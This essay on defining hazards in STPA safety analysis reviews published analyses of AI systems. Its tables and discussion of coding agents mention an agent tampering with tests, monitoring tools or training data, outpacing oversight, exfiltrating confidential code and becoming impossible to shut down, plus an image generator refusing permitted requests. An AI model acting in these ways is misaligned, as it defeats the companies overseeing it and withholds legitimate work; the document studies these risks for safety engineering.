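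What counts as a hazard depends on the system's purpose and on how the model is released. A homework tutor for children doesn't need to write exploit code, so its developer can treat that capability as a state to prevent, and can reasonably remove it or choose a model that never had it. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy. The company then has little control over who receives exploit code, and the last state it can prevent is the publication of a model too dangerous to give to everybody.

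The weakness of this reasoning is that a company could remove any capability from its list of hazards by declaring that customers want it. The third criterion doesn't prevent this, because it takes the system's purpose as given. Whether the purpose is worth the danger is for the stakeholders to decide, including the people whose systems an attacker might break into. If the company can't find constraints that would keep exploit code away from attackers, the stakeholders may decide that the model should not have the capability.

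### Hazards that repeat their loss

Some published hazards are hard to tell apart from the loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example "UAV does not complete surveillance mission", which they trace to "loss of mission". If the UAV (an uncrewed aircraft) has not completed its mission, the mission is already lost. Leveson's hazards for a robot that services the Space Shuttle include "damage to the robot", which is also on her list of losses.

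These entries still work as labels, because analysts can trace unsafe commands to them in the third step, but they are less useful for deriving constraints. Inverting the hazard gives "the UAV must complete its surveillance mission", which only repeats the goal. A constraint for when the hazard occurs can prevent little further harm, because the loss has occurred too.

The remedy is to ask what state the system is in shortly before the loss, while someone can still prevent it. For the UAV, the hazard might be "the UAV is too far from its survey area to cover it before it has to return". With a headwind, the mission will fail if nothing changes, but the operators may still be able to change the route or send another aircraft. The analyst should stop moving the hazard earlier when the wording would have to name a component or somebody's mistake, because a statement like "the navigation unit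 drifts" describes a cause, not a hazard.

Leaks of data behave in the same way. Suppose the analyst of the ward traces "the ward leaks patient records" to L-2, the loss of patient privacy. Once an outsider has read the records, the privacy is gone, though the hospital can still warn the parents. An earlier state is:

- H-3: People without permission can open patient records [L-2].

A hospital's records can be open to people without permission for months before anyone takes advantage of it. The first constraint is that only people with permission can open the records. The second is that if others can open them, the hospital must find out and remove that access before they read or copy the records.

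For a team that prepares hospital data to train a model, Rismani and colleagues suggest the hazard "the training dataset is not anonymized", which is also a state that comes before the loss. Identifiable records would not be a hazard on the ward, where the nurses who use the model need to know which record belongs to which infant.

The hazard "Reactor shut down", which Leveson and Thomas trace to the loss of electrical power, nearly repeats that loss. It is also not always a state to prevent, because operators need to shut a reactor down for maintenance or when it gets too hot. "The reactor shuts down while it is within its operating limits and the grid needs its power" would be closer to the state to prevent.

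### Worst cases for a general-purpose model

The definition of a hazard assumes worst-case conditions, which is manageable when the environment is fairly well understood. An aircraft's designers know roughly what weather and terrain it will meet, but almost anyone may use a general-purpose AI model for almost any purpose. A letter it translates may be a blackmailer's, and a person who asks it how a lock works may be a burglar. Almost every state of such a model will lead to a loss in some environment, so the second criterion excludes almost nothing. The third excludes only what the model needs to do, and nobody has a full list of that when its uses are open-ended.

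A narrower boundary helps because it specifies both the purpose and the likely conditions. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" of their text-to-image generator was too vague for an analyst to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and sharing one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. Within that boundary, people can control the spread of false or harmful images through the prompts they enter, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

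Leveson makes a related point with a much simpler machine, an automatic door. Considered alone, the door has one obvious hazard, which is that it closes on someone. In a building, it may also trap people during a fire, and on a train it may open between stations. An engineer could not find the train hazard by studying only the door. The Eclipse Foundation makes a similar point about software, which can harm people only when it runs in some context, so the losses may be meaningful only for the larger system around it.

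Suppose the ward replaced its sepsis model with a general-purpose model that reads the infants' charts. The new model could also write poems or software exploits, but H-1, its time limit and its constraints would stay the same. The analysts would have to redo much of the later work, because a general-purpose model can give bad advice in ways that a simple alarm cannot. They would not need to imagine every possible user, because the users would be the ward's staff.

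The drawback is that each use needs its own analysis, and some dangers span several uses. An attacker might get one part of a plan from a coding assistant and another from a chemistry tutor, both built on the same model, without either service entering a state that its own analysts would call a hazard. The Eclipse Foundation advises analysts to record hazards that they cannot control, because someone else may need to manage the risk. The only organisation able to see both parts of the plan may be the one that runs the model for both services, so its analysis needs a boundary that includes both.

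## How published AI analyses have drawn the line, and what the evidence shows

Proposals to use STPA on AI, including Roel Dobbe's (2022) and Heidy Khlaaf's (2023), both cited by Mylius, came before the worked cases. These cases follow the handbook's procedure fairly closely, but many of their hazards would not meet the handbook's criteria.

In the body of their paper, Rismani and colleagues define a hazard more loosely than the STPA handbook does, as a state or condition that could be "a potential source of harm". That is almost the Guide 51 wording that Leveson rejected, and Mylius attributes the same phrase to traditional methods, in contrast to STPA. But the step-by-step guideline that Rismani and colleagues wrote for other analysts keeps the handbook's definition, and they describe their own search for hazards as largely established practice. The looser wording therefore looks like a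 hasty summary rather than a change of method. Where they drew the boundaries affected their hazards much more than this wording did.

### Boundaries around a process

Rismani and colleagues drew their boundaries around the processes of developing and using each AI system rather than around the model, because developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. For the sepsis warning, this gave three systems: preparing the training data, building and evaluating the model, and using it in the clinic.

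One hazard in the first system is a training dataset with wrong labels. This system includes only the people and records that produce the dataset, so wrong labels are a state of the whole system. If the system were a hospital ward, they would be a cause inside one component. Another hazard, which is easier to miss, is that the dataset contains measurements taken only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the physician's suspicion instead of the infection, and so give no early warning. An analyst who drew a single boundary around the ward might not find this problem until the fourth step, if at all.

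The hazard for the second system is that the team produces a model that falls short of its performance requirements, such as accuracy. This resembles a functional failure, so it leaves out models that meet a flawed specification. Rismani and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which an audit of the alarm model alone could find acceptable performance while an infant still comes to harm because a clinician trusts the alarm too much. A better hazard would be "the team hands over a model that misses infants whom the ward cannot catch in time by other means", because the developers would then have to find out which infants the ward can catch.

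Some of the listed hazards belong to later steps. The hazard list for clinical use includes "The physician misunderstands the output", but this misunderstanding belongs with the loss scenarios, where it also appears as an explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The image generator's safety filters exist to refuse some requests, so "system cannot generate an image" is not always a state to prevent. "The system refuses a request that its rules allow" would work as the hazard instead.

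Mylius drew the boundary around a whole AI company, leaving the internet outside, but all four of the printed hazards have the company's AI agent as their subject. The agent is one component of that system. The first hazard, that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders, could become a state of the company:

- The company has confidential code within reach of a person or program that can send it outside without authorisation [L1, L3, L4, L5].

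The links to the loss of intellectual property, reputation, money and legal compliance are Mylius's own. The company-level version also covers a careless contractor, and it describes the company while its code can still be protected. Mylius used the narrower wording to demonstrate STPA on an existing threat model about one agent. Still, eighteen hazards is well above the number at which Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping. The other three hazards that Mylius prints are particular ways of getting data out, so they could be listed as causes under the company-level hazard.

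### Hazards that describe a weak control

Carlucci and colleagues put the boundary in the same place and wrote eight hazards, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Hazard | What it describes |
|---|---|
| H-1: The agent has more permissions than its task requires | A state of the system |
| H-2: AI output enters the codebase without effective independent verification | An unsafe control action; the state that results is a codebase with unchecked code in it |
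| H-3: Critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated filtering | A cause |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | A state, once the company defines a match |
| H-5: The agent has a task beyond the range for which the company validated it | A state, but one the company needs during testing |
| H-6: The agent acts faster than the company can detect and intervene | A state |
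| H-7: The agent has influenced the tests, monitoring tools or training data | A cause |
| H-8: The company cannot safely roll back or shut down the agent | A state, though it comes close to repeating a loss |

H-3 and H-7 cause harm through somebody's decision. A manager who sees only filtered data may leave an agent running when it should stop, and the filtering explains the mistake. Analysts look for explanations like this in the fourth step, and Carlucci and colleagues' own loss scenarios include one in which feedback arrives late or never. A rough test for such entries is whether the condition could hurt anyone if no other hazard on the list were present. If the agent had only the permissions it needed and the company could always stop it in time, a filtered report would do little harm.

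H-5 has a different problem, which is that it counts validation itself as a hazard, since the company has to give a model a new kind of task to validate the model on it. Adding "outside a test environment" to H-5 would fix this.

In aviation, the hazard describes the aircraft, not the air traffic controllers. Here the equivalent of the aircraft is the company's codebase, but only H-2 comes close to describing its condition. The other hazards mostly describe weak controls, so inverting them into constraints produces controls. Even the constraint from H-2, that AI output must undergo independent verification, is already a remedy. A hazard such as "the company is running code that nobody there has approved" would let the engineers choose more review, fewer permissions or something else.

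In Carlucci and colleagues' defence, they had listed loss of control over the codebase as one of their losses, and weak controls come just before that loss. Their constraints also go further than the handbook requires. Besides preventing and responding to each hazard, the company must recover after a loss, for example by undoing every change the agent made with permissions it should not have had. The eight hazards therefore produce 24 constraints.

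Barrett and colleagues go further in the same direction. In their framework's summary tables, the hazard entry is often "System safety constraint X not met". Analysts get constraints by inverting hazards, so the entry is circular until somebody supplies X. A placeholder is reasonable in a template meant for any AI system, but the hazard column in their worked example still consists largely of unmet constraints, and those entries don't include the one hazard that the example defines.

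### System or environment?

In that example, a national intelligence agency's AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags signs of a planned bombing to human officers. The only loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the only hazard is an "unidentified bombing threat".

The threat comes from the plotters, who are part of the environment in the way that a mountain is for an aircraft. Only the word "unidentified" describes the agency, and it takes in plots that never appear in any message the agency can read. A version about the system would be:

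- The agency holds messages that reveal a planned bombing and has not acted on them within the time limit [L-1].

This hazard covers both a plot that the AI misses and a correct flag that no officer follows up. Like the hazard of untreated sepsis on the ward, it needs a counterpart, because otherwise the agency could avoid it by treating everybody as a bomber. Barrett and colleagues include keeping false alarms within limits among the system's goals, and one row of their tables adds "people impacted by false alarms" to the losses. But the list of losses that opens the example omits those people, so the analysis has no hazard for them. Asking at the outset who has a stake in the system would probably have produced one, since the agency is reading people's private messages.

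### Hazards for systems that nobody can take apart

Looking for broken parts reveals little when the controller is a single neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error. They kept the first step unchanged, including the handbook's three criteria, and rebuilt the later ones. They replaced the analysis of a control structure with a method that splits the mission into phases and tests the trained network in each, adding disturbances such as wind and sensor noise.

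One published analysis uses the example of a drone that delivers packages in a forest. It lists three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Failing to reach the destination restates the loss of the mission, and the published constraints cover only the distance from obstacles. The obstacle hazard is a good one, though, because the operating requirements set the minimum distance at 0.25 metres. The researchers can therefore check for it in every test flight without knowing why the network steered as it did. The hazard also doesn't refer to any component, which is an advantage here because the system has no separate components.

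In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) list what each stakeholder values, turn the values into losses, and then ask which "system behaviors" could lead to each loss. They do not identify hazards as system states in between. They study agents built on large language models (LLMs) that can operate other software. In their example, an agent resolving clashes in a user's calendar moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and tells the user's colleagues why. For the loss of privacy, the behaviour is putting private information in an email.

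As with a leak of patient records, it is too late to prevent the loss once this happens, but in practice they intervene earlier. They want a separate program to inspect each action before the agent carries it out, and to block any email containing information that is private to someone other than the recipient. The program looks for a message that is ready to go to the wrong person, and that state is a valid hazard. Behaviours suit their purpose because they are easy to turn into rules that software can enforce.

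Starting from stakeholders also gave Doshi and colleagues a second rule, which is in tension with the first. The agent must notify the other people at a meeting whenever it moves an event, because they value prompt news of changes. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program soon found leaks of private data without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people. This is strong evidence about the rules in the model, but the search cannot reveal a loss that nobody listed, because there would be no rule to check.

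### Hazards drafted by language models

Listing losses for every stakeholder takes time, and a language model can do much of the drafting. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, or about eight hazards per loss. The hazard stage took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then used the model, with a person supervising, to merge similar hazards, which left 50.

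Fifty hazards are still too many to review easily, and their quality varies. "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions" is a state to prevent, and Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated it unaided. The lack of a central dashboard for monitoring is a missing remedy rather than a state to prevent. The lack of support for customisation hardly differs from the loss they trace it to, "lack of personalization". They illustrated the later steps with three hazards, about personalisation, monitoring and the withdrawal of consent, and left out the one about dangerous trails, which stakeholders who had ranked their losses would surely have chosen first.

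Hong and colleagues looked for hazards beyond the usual system boundary because they think a fixed boundary hides both risks and solutions. Widening the list of stakeholders already addresses much of this problem, since losses may fall outside the boundary. A hazard outside the boundary is less useful unless the analyst also identifies someone who can enforce the corresponding safety constraint.

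*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool that has a language model draft an entire STPA. For the third step, the software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. Losses and hazards have no such grid, so the model writes them freely. The software can therefore check that the analysis covers every listed command, but not that it covers every stakeholder. A team using a tool like this should spend its own time on the losses first.

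### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas make the broadest claim for STPA, writing in their handbook that in comparisons with older methods it found everything those methods found, and more. The comparisons counted causal scenarios, which analysts produce in the last step. STPA could have found more of them largely because it models the control structure, with little contribution from the order in which the team wrote its losses and hazards. Leveson and Thomas also developed the method, so the same result from other researchers would strengthen their claim.

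Google's pilot study, which Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021, has the same limitation. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months on the reliability of Google's services found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Finding so much with so little labour counts against the complaint that STPA is too slow for software companies. But the judgement about prevention was made in hindsight, Thomas is STPA's co-developer, and Mylius's account does not separate the contribution of each step. Everybody involved also presumably agreed that an outage was a loss, so they had an easier job than the sepsis and storyboarding teams.

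Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on text-to-image models. The latter is an older method that examines how each part or process step can fail. They concluded that STPA was more structured and took better account of how a company organises its development. Machine learning practitioners they asked about both methods particularly liked that STPA starts with harms. This suggests that people find the first step helpful, but it doesn't show whether the step changes what an analysis finds.

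The text-to-image case offers firmer evidence. Rismani and colleagues followed the original procedure without altering it to bring out social and ethical risks. It still produced the sociotechnical losses on their list. It also led them to see that filters built around English words may influence how the language changes, a problem they believed nobody had recognised before. The lead author needed ten to twelve hours for each of the three boundaries. The case shows that the ordinary first step can identify concerns well beyond physical safety, but a single case without a comparison group cannot show that another method would have missed them.

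### Would another analyst write the same list?

Carlucci and colleagues state that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for a qualitative method, and argue that STPA makes the analysts' judgements open to audit without removing them. A reviewer can indeed question a documented hazard, but the constraints a company ends up with may still depend on which team it hires.

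Carlucci and colleagues' analysis can be roughly compared with Mylius's. Both concern an AI agent working on a company's internal code, both put the boundary around the company, and four of the six losses on each list match. The hazards have much less in common. The hazards Mylius prints are things the agent does, while Carlucci and colleagues' are mostly weaknesses in the company's oversight. The analyses had different purposes and were not independent, since Carlucci and colleagues cite the earlier analysis and thank Mylius for comments. Still, the comparison suggests that analysts may agree on losses more readily than on hazards. If so, two teams can use a shared list of losses to compare very different hazards.

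How useful those links are depends on how selective the analysts were. In the insulin analysis, Rismani and colleagues link each of the six hazards to all four losses. Carlucci and colleagues make 37 of 48 possible links. Links this dense cannot do much to help rank the hazards. The worst-case definition is part of the reason, because with enough bad luck almost any hazard leads to almost any loss. But leaving links out can be worse. The sepsis analysis links a training dataset that is too small to lost time and quality but not to an infant's death, though a model trained on too little data could certainly miss a dying infant. Analysts could keep all the links and mark the most serious loss for each hazard, which would at least give them an order to work in.

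Agreement between analyses is hard to measure because analysts can word the same item differently. Tetteh and colleagues' tool compares analyses by different language models, and an early version showed total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words raised the measured agreement, and matching by meaning raised it by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. Comparisons of human analysts would have the same problem, since "the agent has excess permissions" and "access controls are too loose" may be one hazard or two.

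To test the loss-first step on its own, researchers could give several teams the same description of an AI system. Half the teams would agree on losses before writing hazards, and the other half would start with hazards. Reviewers who did not know which method each team had used would match the hazards by meaning and count the serious ones each group had missed. Mylius recommends a company pilot that would compare STPA's findings with those of the company's existing methods and track the cost. That pilot would be worth doing, but it would test only the later steps if it took its hazards from a threat model, as Mylius's own analysis did.
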